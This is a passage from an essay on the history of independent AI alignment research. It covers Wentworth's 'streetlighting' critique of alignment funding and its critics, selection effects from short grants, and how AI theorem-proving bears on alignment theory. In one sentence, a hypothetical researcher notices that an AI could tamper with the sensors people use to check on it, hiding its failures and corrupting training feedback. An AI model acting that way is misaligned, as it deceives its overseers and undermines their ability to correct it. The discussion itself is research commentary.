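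If MIRI had this much influence, its loss of confidence should have discouraged other people, and Kosoy thought it did. In a comment on Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), she wrote that when MIRI essentially declared defeat, many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed. She added that its extreme pessimism sapped motivation, because people who believed it had little reason to try. She credited MIRI with real progress and with supporting her, but thought it had been something of an echo chamber, was poorly organised and had too little interest in earlier research.

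Sparse autoencoders fit this explanation worst. The method came from neuroscience and machine learning, and the independents learned about it from Conjecture. Turner's shard theory fits only partly, because it questions an assumption behind much of the older theory, that an agent has a single fixed goal. Kosoy works on some of the same problems as MIRI, but most of her methods come from learning theory.

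It is hard to separate MIRI's influence from funders' taste because some people, such as Hubinger, belonged to both groups.

### Short grants and visible results

A grant of six or twelve months usually ends before a new theory is ready to use. If researchers need something to show when they reapply, short grants would push them away from conceptual work, which is the opposite of the pattern among the best-known independents.

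Wentworth made the most detailed case for it in December 2024, in *The Field of AI Alignment*. He compared most of the field to a drunk man who loses his keys in a park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there. By "streetlighting" he meant choosing problems because they are easy, whether or not humanity's survival depends on solving them. He assumed that most researchers did this, linked to posts that argued the point, and tried to explain how it had happened. He apologised in advance for speculating unfairly about other people's thinking.

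His main explanation is selection. Two new researchers, Alice and Bob, join MATS or AI Safety Camp or get a short grant:

- **Alice** works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check. After a few months she understands much better why this is hard, realises that she has made no headway, and moves to technical governance.
- **Bob** works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge answers they couldn't check alone. After a few months he has some small results. He feels that he is making progress, his funders can see it, and he continues.

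The effect can be large even if funders value hard and easy problems equally. Suppose 100 newcomers divide evenly between a hard problem and an easy one. By the end of each grant, 20% of those on the hard problem have results, as do 80% of those on the easy one, and only people with results get another grant. After one round, 10 people remain on the hard problem and 40 on the easy one. After two rounds, 2 and 32 remain, so the hard problem's share has fallen from 50% to 6%. These figures are invented to illustrate how quickly the process could work. The shift would happen whether or not the easy problem is worth solving, and Wentworth acknowledged that easy problems might be the right ones.

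He described a similar process at AI companies. A chief executive who wants to win the race to build powerful AI consults two safety thinkers. One believes racing is incompatible with safety, while the other's views can be loosely read as allowing it. The executive adopts the more convenient view as company policy, and it becomes even more convenient as it spreads through the company.

Wentworth thought selection was only part of the explanation, because newcomers often turn to easier problems long before a grant ends. His third character, Carol, also studies how to elicit an AI's knowledge. She notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, which would hide its failures and ruin the feedback that training depends on. She wonders for a few seconds whether anyone could manage without reliable sensors, sees nowhere to start, and flinches. Then she returns to an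 easier problem and justifies the choice. She may say the full problem is impossible without some simplifying assumption, or that her work will help near-term AI systems, which can then solve the rest. Most often, he thought, she never asks whether her work helps with superintelligence, because the people around her treat that work as useful.

He mostly blamed recruitment. As he understood it, most newcomers had recently come through effective altruism clubs at universities, which attracted fairly typical science and engineering students. He thought the core problems required roughly the ability and knowledge of a physics postdoc, though not the qualifications, since he had only an undergraduate degree himself. He later explained in the comments that he mainly meant physicists' large stock of applied mathematics. People usually start on a hard problem by noticing that it resembles something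 they already understand, and physicists have more to compare it with.

His example of the right crowd was ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. He thought that most people there could see ways to approach the hard problems and that many were making progress. He wanted theorists to have more venues of their own and to form a community mostly separate from the rest of the field. Alignment theory already covered more than agent foundations. In July 2025, Kumar (2025) asked for problems to present at ODYSSEY, another theory conference, in *contributing to an open problems list*. The topics collected or planned by then included AI oversight and singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how neural networks learn.

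Several of the cases resemble Wentworth's characters. MIRI, much like Alice, worked on a hard problem for years, decided that it would not solve it in time, and moved into policy. MATS began with several mentors known for conceptual work and later became mostly empirical. Turner got stuck on shard theory, then quickly got results from steering vectors. But the LTFF approved $220,000 for him to work on both shard theory and interpretability, so a lack of money did not force him to give up the theory.

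Wentworth and Kosoy fit the selection model worst. Funders paid them for years without experimental results, because managers trusted either the researcher or the referees. Theorists can also produce visible output by writing forum posts, which take less time than a finished theory. Short grants are therefore a better explanation of why conceptual work became less prominent than of why it was prominent among independents.

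### Replies to Wentworth

Some of the sharpest criticism came later, when LessWrong users reassessed posts from 2024. One reviewer thought much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was a reasonable preference for tractable problems. The strength of this objection depends on whether partial solutions help. A safeguard that works only on moderately capable AI could still be valuable if those systems do much of the later safety research, but if only a full solution is enough, many successes on easier problems may be worth little.

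The same reviewer wrote that Wentworth was wrong about the technical backgrounds of MATS participants, but gave no figures. If participants are more skilled than he assumed, poor recruitment is a weaker explanation for their choice of topics. The story of Alice and Bob would still hold, because very able people can fail to get results in a few months too. A more sympathetic reviewer found the idea of flinching insightful, but thought researchers with good taste could do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the central problem.

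Leo Gao, another critic, compared Wentworth to the language researchers who had dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching. They were sure real progress had to address the essence of language, and larger networks eventually proved most of them wrong. Gao also pointed out that most work in any field is poor. Wentworth agreed, but said that in alignment the poor work was also the most popular. Gao replied that popularity had been a bad guide in AI too. Many academics had disliked GPT-2, and hardly anyone had noticed an important paper on how models improve with scale.

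The two largely agreed about interpretability. Wentworth said interpretability might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have. This narrows his criticism of independents considerably, since interpretability received more of the LTFF's research money for individuals than any other identifiable topic.

Another commenter rejected the choice of Alice and Bob's problems, arguing that theorists' worst-case objections to both methods did not rule out a workable combination of imperfect techniques. On this view, Alice may have stopped at the first obstacle, and Bob's small results may have been real progress.

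Other readers thought Wentworth had overlooked the weaknesses of theory. One argued that agent foundations lacks reliable feedback, so researchers can produce impressive mathematics without learning whether it has any practical use. A defender answered that natural abstractions was an exception, because different trained networks seem to develop similar representations. But this evidence is indirect, and it doesn't show whether a theorist could use those representations to control an advanced AI.

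Another question was how to fund the people Wentworth wanted. One commenter thought the work required a willingness to stay confused for years, as Darwin and Einstein had. Another pointed out that if good research shows no results for years, funders will find it hard to choose whom to support, and admitted having no solution. A physics PhD student who wanted to help could think of only one option, MATS, and feared it would lead to streetlight research.

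Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a theorist who helped to organise ILIAD, had the most to gain from Wentworth's argument. He was flattered by the praise but refused to dismiss mainstream research. He found sparse autoencoders exciting and considered research on debate vitally important. He thought mathematical theory was neglected and might prove crucial, but might also come too late or fail altogether. He warned that sweeping attacks on mainstream research would antagonise people and make it harder to win support for agent foundations. One reader replied that mainstream work was valuable but had so many more people that an extra researcher would add more by working on theory, which is a reason to fund more theorists.

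### AI that proves theorems

In autumn 2026, AI systems proved major theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades or longer. Much of the discussion about what AI's progress in mathematics means for alignment theory took place earlier in the year, when the results were less dramatic. Researchers mostly argued about which parts of a theorist's job AI could do.

AI helps most with proving clearly stated conjectures. Wentworth and Lorell's conjecture about stochastic latents was precise enough for them to offer a prize. After Gillen and Harwood found the mistake, a new proof took about ten months. A system that could settle such questions in a day would be very useful to a team of two, and computer-checked proofs would make the team less dependent on volunteers who read the details. Kosoy has already used AI models to write most of a paper from her notes.

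Choosing what to prove is harder to automate. Resolution suggested that finding good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and said that AI did not yet have the judgement of the best human researchers. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted in *The Month AI Conquered Math*, similarly said that his company's model was not creating new branches of mathematics.

Agent foundations depends heavily on this judgement. In a 2026 LessWrong discussion, *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, one commenter thought many of the field's problems were either ill-defined or too hard to make progress on, and a working mathematician agreed. To solve MIRI's problem of the $5 and $10 bills, for example, a theorist must first decide how an agent should reason about an action it won't take, which is partly a philosophical question. AI can work out the consequences of whatever rule the theorist chooses, but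 a proof can't show that the rule was the right one.

AI can also suggest problems. A mathematician in the same discussion announced a collection of more than 100 pages of open problems in AI safety, which Claude and GPT had generated while he was writing a survey. People still have to decide which problems matter. Another participant, who had worked on agent foundations, doubted that anyone could direct mathematicians to the important parts, because few people seemed willing to live with an unresolved question for years.

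These arguments favour paying a lone theorist who is good at finding definitions. The same stipend now buys much more mathematics, because the theorist can hand over many of the proofs. Resolution expects new ideas and research directions to be especially valuable once automation works, and it suggested creating postdoc-like positions for younger researchers with their own agendas.

But Resolution also gave reasons to prefer a large organisation. AI companies may keep their best models from outsiders who lack strong security, and running many AI researchers at once is expensive. It also expects progress to come from combining different theories, which is easier when the people behind them work together. Resolution was raising money for such an organisation, so it had an interest in stressing the benefits of size. Still, the access problem also arose in Turner's work on Gemini, and a lone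 theorist might similarly have to use weaker models.

Demski, Garrabrant and their colleagues have chosen the larger organisation. Gillen said he joined partly for the chance to speed up their research with AI, though he was unsure how much it would help. Faster proofs would help little if the theory still needs ten years of conceptual work. Gillen also thought their work was unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and considered slowing the development of superintelligence a higher priority.

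When Resolution launched, it did not plan to hire researchers who still needed substantial mentoring, and it admitted that this might reduce their opportunities. But Gillen's team plans to take on interns and junior researchers later, and Resolution's grant includes a small budget for research elsewhere.

Many more mathematicians may be available. The writer who started the LessWrong discussion reported that academics feared for their jobs and that senior researchers were leaving for AI companies, often without having thought about the risks. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, went to OpenAI to work on safety. He argued in *AI Safety and Mathematics* that mathematics might play a big role in making superintelligent systems safe. A small stipend can't match an AI company's salary, but it may appeal to mathematicians who object to working for such a company.

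Such an arrangement has old precedents. *Math after AI* (2026) describes how nobles and rulers supported mathematicians for centuries, before academies and research universities took over much of that role. Its author also believes that nobody would stay in the profession without enjoying the process of doing mathematics. If AI takes over the part that theorists enjoy most, a stipend well below industry pay may attract fewer of them.

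Funders will also find it harder to choose. In one version of Wentworth's story, funders stop supporting Alice because she has nothing to show. With a good enough AI, she could submit a dozen correct theorems about an unhelpful definition, and so could every other applicant. Computer-checked proofs would have settled whether Kosoy's theorems were correct, but Habryka would still have had to ask other people whether the theorems mattered.
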